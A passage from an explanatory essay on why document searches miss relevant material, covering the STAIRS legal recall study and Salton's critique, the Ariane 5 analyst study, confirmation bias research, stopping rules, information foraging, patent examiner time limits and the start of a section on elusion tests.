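Blair and Maron concluded that word search worked badly on large collections and that having people assign subject terms to documents was a better investment. Gerard Salton, a Cornell computer scientist who had spent years on automatic text search, disagreed in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986). He did not dispute the 20% figure but argued that it was normal, and even good, for a search with such high precision. He compared it with two older tests. One was of Medlars, a medical literature service where trained indexers assigned the subject terms, and the other was a NASA test that compared assigned terms with a word search of titles and abstracts.

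| Test | Documents | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STAIRS, word search | almost 40,000 | 20% | 79% |
| Medlars, narrow searches | over 700,000 | 19% | 80% |
| Medlars, average | over 700,000 | 58% | 50% |
| Medlars, broad searches | over 700,000 | 89% | 20% |
| NASA, assigned subject terms | 44,000 | 56% | 74% |
| NASA, words in titles and abstracts | 44,000 | 78% | 63% |

The narrow Medlars searches did about as well as STAIRS, although people had indexed every Medlars document. The broad searches returned 500 to 600 documents, which is a lot to read but fewer than the thousands Blair and Maron had warned about. Salton also pointed out that Blair and Maron had never compared word search with human indexing on the lawsuit's files, so they had no data of their own to support preferring human indexing.

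The last objection is correct, and Blair later conceded that they had made no such comparison. He explained that their verdict was harsh partly because of the expense. In the late 1970s, typing a document into STAIRS cost $26, or about a million dollars for the collection. By 1996 most documents were created on a computer, and he accepted that simple word search was arguably better than nothing.

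Salton's point about broad searches is weaker. He himself suggested that the Medlars lists stayed short because the collection covered all of biomedicine, so most of it was easy to exclude. The lawsuit's documents all concerned one project and shared much of their vocabulary.

Blair doubted the Medlars figures. Recall depends on how hard the evaluators look for missed documents, so a careless evaluator reports high recall. Blair wrote, following Swanson, that older studies had relied on biased methods, such as asking experts what a search should have found. If he is right, Medlars would have missed more than its figures show. That would help Salton's argument by making STAIRS look better in comparison, but it would also weaken it, because the 89% recall for broad searches would no longer show that a lawyer could get most of the documents by reading a few hundred more.

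According to Blair, he and Maron answered Salton point by point in 1990. In 1996 he added results from tests of two STAIRS features. An engineer had spent 18 months building a thesaurus, but it led to no relevant documents that ordinary searching had missed. STAIRS could also rank results by five formulas that counted words, and none of the rankings matched the lawyers' judgements of importance. But the formulas counted words only in the retrieved documents. Salton had criticised STAIRS for this, arguing that a program should weight words by how rare they are in the whole collection, so Blair's test did not show that Salton's kind of ranking would have failed.

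### Ranked search and search by meaning

Current search tools mostly rank documents, as Salton wanted, instead of requiring an exact match. Many also search by meaning. A model converts the query and each document into lists of numbers that are closer together when the meanings are similar, and the tool returns the documents nearest to the query. A search for "accident" can return a memo about an "unfortunate situation". A search for "trap correction" would probably still have trouble finding documents that say "air truck", because the ordinary meanings of the two terms are unrelated.

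*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) measured the gain on factual claims whose evidence lay in a snapshot of Wikipedia. Software that combined word matching with search by meaning had all the evidence among its candidates for 111 of 128 claims, compared with 86 for word matching alone. This test was easier than the lawyers' task because the software had to find only the evidence that annotators had marked for each claim, not every relevant document. Results were much worse for 99 claims whose annotators had cited web pages. The collection contained all the cited pages for only 39 of these claims, and the combined search found all the pages for nine.

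Ranking also changes where documents drop out. A report that uses different words from the query may now be in the list, but at position 900. *Analytical Search* (2026) notes that designers usually tune ranked search for precision among the top results because they assume a person will look at only a few. That suits someone who wants one good answer. For an analyst it may strengthen the illusion, because the first page has better documents than before while the rest remain out of sight. In an experiment with Google, *You can't see what you can't see* (2019) found that up to 20.3% of the relevant results appeared only when people searched without personalisation. These results tended to rank low, where few people look.

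Members of the public overrate their searching mainly when the task is hard. In a study by Singer, Norbisrath and Lewandowski, described in *Misplaced trust?* (2021), people greatly overestimated their success on complex search tasks. *Ordinary Search Engine Users assessing Difficulty, Effort, and Outcome* (2012) found that users on simple tasks judged correctly in 279 of 295 cases whether they could find the right result. A searcher can recognise the answer to a simple question, but gets no sign that the set is complete when a question needs many documents.

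Recent evidence about professionals is indirect. In *When tools aren't enough*, Butler (2026) writes for the legal-tools vendor Thomson Reuters that lawyers have adopted AI discovery tools faster than they have learned the statistics needed to defend the results. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from the electronic discovery trade association ACEDS, warns that even reviewers who check their work can overestimate recall if they sample only the documents they did not review. Both warnings suggest that overconfidence has survived the new tools, but neither source measures what lawyers believe they have found. The industry still relies on the 1985 study. EDRM, another electronic discovery group, calls it the clearest illustration of the problem, but describes the 20% as a comparison with the full collection. The figure was actually a maximum, based on samples from selected parts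 of the collection.

A direct test would be to ask searchers what share of the relevant documents they think they have found and compare the answer with the actual share. *SeekerGym* (2026) does something similar with AI search agents. An agent collects passages from a single document, then estimates, from 0 to 1, how much of the document they cover. Researchers could ask lawyers and analysts the same question at the end of a search, in a collection whose relevant documents are already known.

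## Checking reports against one another: conflicts, repeated errors and outdated claims

After opening reports, analysts have to decide which statements to believe. The articles on the Ariane rocket disagreed about why it failed and what happened afterwards. Patterson and colleagues used the session records to trace the inaccurate statements in the briefings to three sources. Analysts filled gaps with assumptions that did not hold for this rocket, repeated errors from articles they had read, and relied on claims that had once been correct but were out of date.

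### Other people's explanations

The researchers had expected the analysts to use abductive inference, or inference to the best explanation, as a doctor does when listing the diseases that could cause a patient's symptoms and picking the most likely one. The main clue about the rocket was that both guidance units shut down together, which pointed to the software. The rocket had also rolled unexpectedly as it climbed. A software fault did not explain the roll, so a full account also needed an unrelated mechanical problem.

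The recordings contained very little reasoning of this kind. By the time the analysts read about the accident, other people had already chosen explanations and presented mainly the facts that fitted them. The analysts compared these explanations and judged them by cues such as how late an article appeared, who published it and whether it was a translation. Patterson and colleagues call this working with second-order data.

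The analysts were skilled at reading these cues, but someone who works this way depends on the writers for the facts as well as the explanation. A reporter who blames the steering has no reason to mention that both guidance units shut down, so a person who reads only that article sees nothing that conflicts with its explanation. A second article with a different explanation may be the only warning that the first could be wrong.

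### The insurance that did not exist

One analyst said in the briefing that insurance would cover the loss of the Cluster satellites. None of the documents that analyst had opened contained the claim. Owners often insure their satellites, but nobody could insure against this loss of about $500 million, because the satellites were a unique design flying on the first launch of a new rocket.

Other assumptions helped. Analyst 2 correctly assumed that Ariane 5 would eventually replace Ariane 4 and used this to estimate the effects of the failure. Analyst 4 assumed that the rocket had carried a payload and tried to find out what it was, which kept him from putting the assumption in his briefing unchecked.

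### Why the rocket swivelled

Analysts 6 and 7 both read two articles that gave incompatible reasons for the rocket's sudden swivel. One was a translation of an Italian article, dated 5 July 1996, two weeks before the inquiry published its findings. Its writer claimed that the guidance units had reset themselves in mid-flight and taken the rocket's position at that moment as their new reference point. If so, the main computer had received incorrect guidance data. The other article, dated 16 September, correctly reported that the units had shut down and were sending only diagnostic data.

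Analyst 6 opened the July article first and, as he read, used its account to explain the swivel aloud. He opened the September article last. By then he was trying to work out why testing had missed the software fault, and he gave no sign of noticing that the article contradicted his account of the swivel. He repeated the story about the reset in his briefing.

Analyst 7 opened the September article first and did not comment on this point. He then talked through a third article, dated 29 July, which gave the same explanation. When he reached the translated article, he noticed that the two accounts contradicted each other. He admitted that the wrong one sounded good, and he found it hard to believe that the rocket would have flown without any guidance data. He chose the 29 July account because it was later, was not a translation and came from a more authoritative source. But in his briefing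 he said that the units had gone into a diagnostic "reset" mode, using the term from the article he had rejected.

Patterson and colleagues conclude that noticing a conflict takes effort. The reader has to interpret a passage, remember what another article claimed and see that the two are incompatible, and the software showed only one article at a time. The two men read the articles in opposite orders, and each kept the explanation he read first. This may be a coincidence, since there were only two people, but some experiments on early opinions have found a similar tendency.

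### The satellites that engineers rebuilt

The day after the explosion, a scientist on the Cluster project told a reporter that the mission was dead and that there was no time or money to build four more satellites. A month later, reporters wrote that the agency might rebuild one of the four. After two months they wrote that it would rebuild either one or all four, and after seven months that it would rebuild all four. The predicted date of the rocket's second flight also changed, from September 1996 to 30 October 1997, when it flew.

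Analyst 6 opened seven articles, and only two discussed the future of the satellites. One was the interview with the scientist, and the other, from 5 July, questioned why such costly satellites had been on a test flight but made no direct prediction. He told the researchers that the agency could not afford more satellites and had given up the experiment. The question was about "immediate impacts", so he could have reported the cancellation as what people expected in June, but he presented it as the outcome.

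The analyst could not have learned the final decision from the nine high-profit documents, even if he had read them all. The last of them came out in September 1996, months before anyone reported that all four satellites would fly again.

Updates of this kind are hard to find because they concern a side issue. The inquiry's findings produced a burst of articles with obvious titles, but a decision about the satellites might take up one paragraph of an article about something else. Many of the analysts remarked that early reports were incomplete, but few looked for the information that came out later.

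### What agreement between sources can show

Intelligence analysts regard checking claims against independent sources as a large part of the value of their work. Agreement between such sources can make a claim much more likely to be true. Suppose a reporter will publish a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, and the analyst initially thinks it is as likely to be true as false. After one report, the probability that the claim is true is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. If a second, equally reliable reporter investigates separately and agrees, it rises to 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. A third brings it to 98%.

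If the second and third reporters copied the first, the probability is still 80%, but false corroboration will lead an analyst who counts three sources to believe it is 98%. Chin, Kuchar and Wolf (2009), in *Exploring the Analytical Processes of Intelligence Analysts*, observed five analysts working on two invented cases. One of them described a cause of false corroboration, "circular reports", which rest on other analysts' conclusions instead of on collected facts. Another refused to use anyone else's analysis without first seeing the sources behind it.

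The rocket study contains a less obvious example. Patterson and colleagues point out that analyst 7 overlooked some support for the account he chose. The September article he had already opened agreed with the one from 29 July. But both articles contain nearly the same sentence, in which the diagnostic data were "interpreted as flight data and used for flight control calculations". Both writers probably took it from the inquiry board, so the second article added little support. This did no harm because the board was right, but both articles would have repeated any mistake it had made.

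Patterson and colleagues argue that requiring two independent, authoritative sources would probably have prevented the first two kinds of error. An analyst who looked for two sources on the insurance would have found none, and might have discovered that the satellites were uninsured. A second source on the swivel would have contradicted the translated article.

The rule does not protect against outdated claims. In June 1996, two reporters could have separately interviewed two project scientists, received honest and well-informed answers, and both reported that the mission was over. Their agreement is good evidence of what people expected in June, but not of what the agency decided months later. Finding more reports from June makes the problem worse, because reports of the old claim then outnumber reports of the correction.

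In their technical report, Patterson and colleagues present analyst 6's claim about the satellites as a case where someone followed the rule and was still wrong. This is generous to him, because only one of the two articles he relied on predicted the end of the programme. Their journal article describes the other as weak support. The argument about dates still holds.

The rule also protects less against plain errors than they suggest when all the reports come from the first few days. Reporters writing the morning after an explosion have the same incomplete information and can reach the same wrong conclusion without copying one another. Analyst 9 blamed the steering based on one such story, and a second story from the same day might have agreed with it.

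### Careful methods that analysts drop

Nearly every analyst in the rocket study had some trouble checking claims. Some never looked for a second source, and some missed conflicts between articles they had opened. Others forgot which article a claim came from, or lost count of how many independent articles supported or contradicted it. Some treated two descriptions as confirming each other when both came from the same source.

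When asked, the analysts described checking that independent sources agreed by printing out articles and going through them repeatedly with highlighter pens, one theme at a time. During the sessions they skipped this or did much less of it, and they said they tended to drop it at work too when they were busy. Patterson and colleagues contrast them with blood bank experts, who routinely collect independent evidence both to confirm the antibody they suspect and to rule out the others. The comparison is limited because blood banks can run more tests, while the analysts could use only existing documents.

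The analysts in the study by Chin and colleagues also said they often abandoned a systematic approach when time was short, and did much of the analysis in their heads without recording the steps. They had more time for one of the invented cases, four to eight hours over two weeks, and worked on it carefully. All five printed the documents, although they had received them electronically. One saved eighteen versions of his spreadsheet so he could recover facts he had deleted as irrelevant.

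The five spent a lot of effort on discrepancies when they worked together on the other case. The police reports placed several cash machine robberies at a cemetery, and the group worked out that the name referred to the surrounding neighbourhood. Another entry listed a rape and murder where connected material described a burglary. The group decided that the entry was wrong and ignored it because they could not verify it. They may have been right, but when a group drops an entry like that, readers of its conclusions will not know that a murder was in question.

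### Evidence against an early view

Analyst 6 may have missed the conflict partly because he had already settled on an explanation. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favor existing beliefs (Nickerson, 1998, *Confirmation Bias*). Most laboratory tests of it have used fewer than ten pieces of evidence, but a few experiments have given professionals tasks closer to their real work.

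In *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989) gave Army intelligence analysts a battlefield scenario and asked which of three routes the enemy would probably attack along. The analysts worked in pairs, chose a route and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three batches of 15 reports. Each batch had three reports supporting each of the two most likely routes and nine neutral ones. After the last batch, the analysts rated how strongly each of the 45 reports supported or contradicted their choice.

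Their confidence was generally high and tended to rise, whichever route they had chosen. They usually recognised that a contrary report was contrary, but gave it less weight than a supporting one. Often they treated it as neutral, and sometimes as a deliberate deception by the enemy. Doubting a report that contradicts a well-supported view can be reasonable, since some reports are false and armies deceive each other. But the two most likely routes had equal numbers of reports, so if the reports were about equally strong, confidence should have stayed roughly where it started.

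Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, looked for the same effect in 24 volunteers, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. The volunteers read 60 pieces of evidence about the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa, whose cause nobody has settled conclusively. They considered three explanations, which were that a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, that static electricity had set off the powder, and that the gun captain had planted a device. After every 15 pieces, they divided 100 points among the explanations. They also rated each piece from −2 (strongly against an explanation) to +2 (strongly for it). Half used an aid called analysis of competing hypotheses, and the other half worked without one.

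The more points people gave an explanation, the more favourably they tended to rate the next batch of evidence for it. The correlation was 0.36 for the 12 people without the aid and 0.31 for all 24, which means that earlier confidence accounted for just under 10% of the variation in the ratings. Only 14 of 984 ratings had the opposite sign to the researchers' own, so people rarely treated evidence for an explanation as evidence against it, or the reverse. Instead, they might give +2 to evidence for their favourite explanation and +1 or 0 to equally good evidence for another.

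The effect was much weaker in people with experience as analysts. Among those who worked without the aid, the correlation was 0.77 for the five people with no experience and 0.18 for the seven with some. The lower correlation is based on only 63 pairs of numbers, so it could be due to chance. The results therefore provide little evidence of the bias in the group most like working analysts.

The correlation may also have another cause. Someone who knows that static electricity can ignite powder would, without any bias, give that explanation more points early on and rate later evidence for it more highly. The volunteers without the aid also rated all 60 pieces of evidence only at the end, when they had already reached a conclusion. Simon, Pham and colleagues provide better evidence that people's opinions affect how they judge the evidence. In an experiment with a decision that rested on 12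 inferences, they altered how favourable one inference was, and concluded that the emerging decision changed how strong the inferences seemed.

Other studies disagree about whether people cling to their first view. Cohen, Freeman and colleagues (1996), in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, tested 43 Army officers, who held on to a hypothesis too long in some problems and gave it up too readily in others. Much of the research on the order of evidence has found that the latest items influence people most. Cheikes and colleagues suggest that this is because those experiments used very little evidence, in some cases only two critical pieces. A meta-analysis in *Predicting Serial Position Effects* concludes that order effects probably depend on the amount of information, whether people must rely on memory and whether they have to answer for their judgements.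 It found no compelling evidence that intelligence analysis differs from other work in this respect.

An early view also helps when it is correct. Research summarised in *The Forensic Confirmation Bias* found that prior information could bias experienced crime scene investigators, but correct information helped them interpret the scene.

Experiments by Tolcott and colleagues and by Cheikes and colleagues suggest that people can usually tell when a report contradicts their view but give it too little weight. Writing down each contrary report as they read it at least keeps analysts from forgetting it later.

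### A log of claims

The American intelligence community's standards, as summarised in War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition*, require analysts to describe the sources behind each conclusion and to distinguish evidence from assumptions. A log can do both, and it can also record dates, which matter most for outdated claims. An analyst could keep one as follows:

1. Write down each claim that may go into the briefing, with the number and date of the document it came from.
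2. Note where the writer got it, such as an eyewitness, an official report or another article. Count claims with the same origin as one source.
3. If no document contains the claim, mark it as an assumption.
4. When a new document contradicts a claim, record the conflict before reading on, even if the claim seems safe.
5. Before writing, run a new search on every claim that events could have changed, limited to dates after the latest document in the log.

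Analyst 6's log might have looked like this if he had also opened the 29 July article:

| Claim | Document | Origin | Conflict or gap | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance units reset in flight | 858, 5 July 1996 | Italian article, translated | Documents 1440 and 1385 | Prefer the accounts that followed the inquiry |
| Units shut down and sent diagnostic data | 1440, 29 July; 1385, 16 September | Probably the inquiry board, so one source | Document 858 | Check the board's own report |
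| Cluster mission is over | News story, 5 June | One project scientist | Nothing later | Search for updates |
| Insurance will cover the satellites | None | Assumption | No source | Search for "insur*" |

For the third claim, he could have searched for:

cluster AND (rebuil* OR replac*)

and limited the results to documents published after 5 June 1996. This would also find articles that mention the rebuilding only in passing, because the search covers the full text and not just the titles.

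The log takes time, which is why analysts drop such methods under pressure. At two minutes an item, logging all 20 items that the coders scored in the rocket briefings would take 40 minutes, longer than the quick group's average session. An analyst with an hour could limit the log to claims that would change the answer if wrong, such as the cause of the accident and the fate of the satellites.

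## Deciding when to stop

Analyst 6 stopped after opening seven of the 184 documents in his home query. He told Patterson and colleagues that nobody seemed likely to have a different opinion, and that from the other titles "it looks like I won't come up with anything new". But he had overlooked a conflict between the last report he opened and his own explanation of the swivel, and he had not opened five high-profit documents in his list.

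He expected the unread reports to repeat facts he already knew, which would have been a good reason to stop if he had been right. But he was judging them by their titles, and someone who already knows that the software failed would expect nothing new from a title like "Board Faults Ariane 5 Software." He also thought that the reports he had read agreed with one another. Readers who miss contradictions overestimate how much reports repeat each other, so this reason for stopping is least reliable for the people who read least carefully.

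Analyst 6 stopped with time left, and researchers have explained such early stopping in several ways. People may stop because they have an answer they consider good enough, because further reading would yield too little for the time it takes, or because they are uncomfortable with uncertainty and want a definite answer. A deadline or a heavy workload may also cut the reading short. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same person, but they call for different remedies. Software that makes new queries easier would help someone who stops to save time, but probably not someone who stops because they want a definite answer.

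### What people say about why they stopped

Most studies of stopping rely on interviews. *Searching and Stopping* (Maxwell, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2015) reports that many of them conclude that people stop when they feel they have found enough. Researchers call this satisficing, which means accepting an adequate answer instead of looking for the best one. In one of these studies, by Zach, decision makers often stopped because they were satisfied, although they believed more information was available.

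Zach's decision makers knew they were leaving information behind, but analyst 6 thought that nothing useful was left. The lawyers who searched the rail system's files were more like analyst 6, because they wrongly believed they had met the high standard they had set. Telling analyst 6 or the lawyers that more documents existed might have sent them back to search, but it changes nothing for a satisficer, who already knows.

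Some researchers have tried to describe more exactly the feeling of having enough information. Nickles and colleagues proposed four stopping rules in 1995, and Browne and colleagues later added a fifth. In 2007 Browne, Pitts and Wetherbe gave 115 students three online searches and asked them why and how they had stopped. The students looked for a television, a job, and a map of an obscure battlefield, Fallen Timbers, and then had to draw the map from memory. Gerhart and Windsor repeated the experiment with 124 students in *Cognitive Stopping Rules in a New Online Reality* (2017), but had them describe the battlefield in words. This table shows how often students in each experiment gave each reason for stopping.

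| Stopping rule | The searcher stops when | Television, 2007 | Television, 2017 | Map, 2007 | Map, 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental list | every item on a list made beforehand has an answer | 55% | 54% | 12% | 6% |
| Single criterion | there is enough on one chosen feature | 16% | 24% | 3% | 6% |
| Magnitude threshold | the total amount feels like enough | 13% | 9% | 49% | 57% |
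| Representational stability | the overall picture stops changing | 9% | 7% | 20% | 19% |
| Difference threshold | new information adds nothing | 0% | 6% | 7% | 11% |
| Other | | 8% | 0% | 10% | 2% |

The students' reasons for stopping depended on how well they knew what they were looking for. Most people can list what they want in a television, and more than half the students worked through such a list. The job search gave similar results. Most students knew nothing about the battle, so they read until they felt they had enough information.

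The figures are rough. In the repeat experiment, 271 students started, but more than half dropped out or gave unusable answers. Three coders sorted the explanations into the five rules. At first they agreed only moderately, scoring about 0.4 where 1 is perfect agreement, and they resolved their disagreements after seeing each other's choices. Students may also not know why they stopped, and answers like "I had enough" explain little.

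An analyst who treated the three parts of the rocket question as a mental list could stop as soon as each part had an answer, right or wrong. Analyst 9 may have done this when he took his notes from a story written the day after the explosion and decided he had enough. Analysts can complete a list or feel they have enough without checking whether their answers are true.

Pitts and Browne (2004), in *Stopping Behavior of Systems Analysts During Information Requirements Elicitation*, studied 54 practising systems analysts, who question a client to find out what a new computer system has to do. The analysts' experience influenced which rules they used for deciding when to stop, and some rules led to more requirements, and more complete ones, than others.

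Analyst 6's rule of stopping when nothing seems new did badly in a simulation. Maxwell and colleagues programmed artificial searchers to collect relevant documents for 20 minutes, using timings and click rates from an earlier study of 48 students. A searcher earned one or two points for each relevant document. In one of the two test collections, searchers who left a list of results after five irrelevant ones in a row averaged 8.6 points, while those who left when a result looked too similar to earlier ones averaged 6.9 or 6.3, depending on how the program measured similarity. The searchers who used similarity also did worst in the other collection.

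That test put the rule at a disadvantage, because relevant documents earned points even if they repeated earlier ones. But the program estimated newness from the short summaries in the list, much as analyst 6 judged it from titles, so that part of the comparison seems fair. The simulation also covered only the decision to leave one list for another, whereas the rocket analysts mostly stayed with one list, and leaving it meant ending the search.

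### Staying longer when a new query is costly

Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card's theory of information foraging compares a searcher to an animal looking for food. It borrows a result from biology by Eric Charnov. An animal that feeds on patches of berries should leave a patch when its rate of finding food there falls below its average for the whole area, including time spent walking between patches. For a searcher, a patch is a list of results, and the walk between patches is writing a new query.

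Suppose each document takes two minutes to read. The first document in each list gives eight new facts, and the next ones give six, four, three, two and one. If a new query takes one minute, a searcher who reads two documents from each list learns 14 facts in five minutes, or 2.8 a minute. A third document would add four facts in two minutes, or 2 a minute, so the searcher should move on to a new query.

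Now suppose a new query takes the analyst eight minutes, because he has to arrange his screen again and work out which documents he has already read.

| Documents read from each list | New facts from the list | Facts per minute if a query takes 1 minute | Facts per minute if a query takes 8 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 2.67 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 14 | **2.80** | 1.17 |
| 3 | 18 | 2.57 | 1.29 |
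| 4 | 21 | 2.33 | **1.31** |
| 5 | 23 | 2.09 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 24 | 1.85 | 1.20 |

He should now read four documents from each list. In 80 minutes, about the average time the slow group spent in the rocket study, he could run five queries, read 20 documents and learn 105 facts. With quick queries, he could run 16, read 32 documents and learn 224 facts. The real gap would be smaller, because different queries return many of the same documents.

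The 48 students took about 15 seconds to enter a query and 21 seconds to examine a document, so a new query took them less time than one more document. Running a new query was much more work for the rocket analysts, because it erased their marks and the layout of their screens. Staying with one list is a reasonable response to that software under foraging theory. The theory also predicts that the same people would run more queries if the software kept their marks, and Patterson and colleagues expected this too.

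The theory does less to explain the differences between the analysts. They all used the same software, but analyst 2 opened 29 documents, while analyst 9 opened four and finished with hours left. A forager with time to spare and a poor list should move on to another list, unless he has a better use for the time.

The comparison with animals is also imperfect, because an animal knows when it has eaten but a reader may not recognise how valuable a document is. The last report Analyst 6 opened was one of his most valuable because it could have corrected his briefing, but he learned nothing from it about the swivel. If most of the reports in a list repeat each other, the average gain will be low even when one of them would overturn the answer.

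### Wanting a definite answer

The psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster attribute early stopping to a trait they call the need for cognitive closure. People with a strong need for closure want a definite answer and dislike ambiguity. They "seize" on an early answer and then "freeze", looking for less information and interpreting what they find to fit that answer. A questionnaire measures the trait with statements such as "I'd rather know bad news than stay in a state of uncertainty".

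Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski used the idea to explain why Israeli military intelligence did not expect the Egyptian attack that began the Yom Kippur War in 1973. Reports from the front described large movements of Egyptian troops, but senior officers believed that Egypt could not defeat Israel's army and did not investigate the reports. This is weak evidence for the theory, because the officers never took the questionnaire. The researchers inferred the officers' state of mind from archives and interviews, already knowing that the attack had happened.

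Wastell, Weeks and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact of Closed-mindedness on the Assessment of Threat*, did use the questionnaire. They gave 40 students 40 minutes to judge how dangerous an invented country would be for a visiting delegation. The information was in a grid of 64 short texts, and the computer recorded which ones each student opened. The researchers compared each of the questionnaire's five parts with how many different texts a student opened, how many they reopened, and how long they spent on each.

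Only one of the 15 comparisons reached the usual 5% threshold, and only just. Students who scored one point higher on the closed-mindedness part, on a scale of 1 to 6, opened eight fewer texts, compared with an average of 36. Chance alone would produce about 0.75 such results in 15 comparisons (15 × 0.05), so this one could easily be luck.

Students who scored higher on another part of the scale, the need for predictability, rated the country as more dangerous, by nine points out of 100 for each point they scored. This held after the researchers allowed for how much each student read, so the difference may reflect how students interpreted the texts. A higher rating was not necessarily worse, though, because the task had no correct answer and the instructions told everyone to look for threats.

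*SINTELLA* (Wastell, Weeks and Duncan, 2009) describes an earlier experiment that had a most likely answer. It asked 50 people, mostly students, to identify a murderer from seven suspects. Those who disliked ambiguity more were more likely to choose a suspect from the first five texts they opened. This fits Kruglanski's idea of seizing, and also what analyst 6 did when he kept his first explanation of the swivel after opening a report that contradicted it. But the p-values were .04, dislike of ambiguity was one of several traits the researchers tested, and none of the participants were intelligence analysts.

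### Less time for each patent

In another version of the same experiment, researchers randomly gave 59 students either 20 or 40 minutes to rate the danger of the invented country. Those with 40 minutes opened 35 different texts on average, and those with 20 minutes opened 34. The students spent only about eight seconds on each text, so even with reopening they needed less than ten minutes for reading, well within either limit.

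Time limits cut American patent examiners' searches short. An examiner decides whether an invention is new and not obvious by searching earlier patents and publications, known as prior art. The law presumes that an application is sound, so an examiner who cannot state a reason to reject it must grant the patent. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, spread over months or years.

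Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used a Patent Office rule that gives examiners about 10 to 15% less time per application with each promotion to a higher pay grade. An examiner who rises from grade 7 to grade 14 ends up with roughly half as much time per application as before.

Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through their careers, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Comparing senior examiners with junior ones would not have isolated the effect of the time allowed, because senior examiners also have more experience, and lenient ones may stay longer in the job. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners did not receive better inventions. Promotions came at different points in careers, and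 some kinds did not change the time allowed, which helped separate the effect of time from the effects of experience and promotion itself.

As promotions left patent examiners less time for each application, they searched less for prior art and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to prepare. The share of applications they granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points between grades 7 and 14. The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Inventions that examiners approved after promotion were less likely to also receive patents from the European and Japanese offices, which have similar standards but devote more resources to each application.

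Time pressure pushed the examiners' mistakes toward letting applications through, because that is the default under the law. Other kinds of work may have defaults too. Johnston's analysts, who started from what their office had already published, might likewise keep the old answer when they ran short of time. If so, a shorter deadline would produce more briefings that agree with the last one, and the agreement would look like confirmation.

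The patent evidence shows a large effect in professionals doing their normal jobs, which makes the rocket analysts' habit of skipping checks when busy more worrying.

### When stopping early makes sense

Everyone who searches a large collection has to stop at some point, and Kruglanski considers a moderate need for closure useful. Without a deadline, someone with no wish for an answer could keep reading indefinitely.

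Another hour of reading is worthwhile if the chance that it corrects a mistake, multiplied by the cost of the mistake, is greater than the cost of the hour. If an analyst's hour is worth $100 and a wrong answer would cost $2,000, the hour is worthwhile if it has more than a 5% chance of correcting a wrong answer. If a wrong answer would cost only $200, the chance has to be above 50%, and the analyst should probably stop.

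Reading more does not always make people more accurate. In the murder experiment, 42% of participants chose the most likely suspect, three times as many as guessing would produce. Those who opened all 64 texts were no more likely to be right than the rest, perhaps because the people who found the case hardest read the most. In the rocket study, analyst 8 spent 27 minutes and made no coded errors.

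Lemley (2001) argued in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* that it makes economic sense for the Patent Office to keep examinations short and remain "rationally ignorant" of whether its patents are valid. Owners sue over or license very few of their patents, and most of the others do no harm. He argued that society should let courts look closely at the few that matter instead of paying for a longer examination of every application.

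IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports an estimate by Frakes and Wasserman that doubling examination time would lower the share of applications granted by 19 percentage points. Examination takes 19 hours on average, so doubling the time for 100 applications would take 1,900 more hours and lead to 19 fewer patents, or 100 hours for each patent refused. If only one in 50 of those patents would ever have caused a dispute (an invented figure), the office would spend 5,000 hours to prevent each dispute, which makes Lemley's argument look strong.

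But this depends on what disputes cost, and a patent lawsuit can be very expensive. Wasserman and Frakes (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, compared the cost of longer examinations with the savings in later litigation and in obtaining patents. They concluded that the savings were larger and that the office should give examiners more time. They disagree with Lemley mainly about the size of these costs, since both sides accept that some examination is too long to be worth its cost.

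Lemley's case for stopping early also depends on someone checking the important answers later. A court can cancel a bad patent years after the examiner granted it, but an official who acts on a briefing the same afternoon may have no chance to correct a mistake in it. For a routine question that nobody will act on for weeks, an analyst can reasonably give a quick answer, say how little he read, and go back to it if the matter becomes important.

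The person who decides to stop searching often does not suffer the consequences of a mistake. A patent examiner who grants a doubtful patent still meets his quota, while the companies that the patent's owner later sues face the legal costs, so stopping early makes sense for the examiner. Likewise, an analyst who stops early saves his own time, while the official he briefs suffers most of the consequences if the briefing is wrong. More training in searching would not change these incentives.

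### Bias or economy?

An experiment could test whether analysts stop early because of a bias or because they are sensibly saving effort. Researchers could randomly give some analysts software that keeps their marks from one query to the next, and tell some that an official will act on their briefing that day. Analysts who are saving effort should run more queries with the better software, and read more when a mistake would do more harm. If neither change makes much difference, and the people who most dislike ambiguity stop first under every condition, the need for closure becomes the better explanation. Researchers could also change the order of the documents. Someone who seizes on an early answer will give a different one when other reports come first, even after reading the same set.

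The order of the documents would also affect when a forager leaves a list, so everyone in that last experiment would have to read every document.

Stopping can also be reasonable given what the searcher wrongly believes. The lawyers would have had good reason to stop if they had found 75% of the relevant documents, as they believed, but they had found 20% at most. To detect this, researchers could ask analysts who have just stopped how likely another hour of reading is to change their answer, and then have them read for another hour. If those who say 5% change their answers about 5% of the time, they are judging well. If they change them 40% of the time, they are underestimating that chance, and sampling the unread documents would help them more than advice to be patient.

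The rocket study came close to this with analyst 9, who changed his account of the cause when the researchers had him read on. That is one case, and nobody had asked him for an estimate. He also had little reason to be thorough the first time, since only researchers were waiting for his briefing. The analysts might all read further if the question came from a real official.

Analyst 6 would presumably have put his chance of learning anything new near zero. Some of the five high-profit documents left in his list probably contradicted his account of the swivel, but he had already overlooked the contradiction in one report he read.

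## Testing how much has been missed

Analyst 6 believed the unopened reports would add nothing, and he could have tested that belief by opening some of them at random. Lawyers call this an elusion test, and researchers who review medical studies have built statistical stopping rules on the same idea. Another method compares what two people found and uses the overlap to estimate how much both of them missed.

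### The elusion test

The tester draws a random sample from the documents that nobody has read or that reviewers have rejected, and reads all of it.

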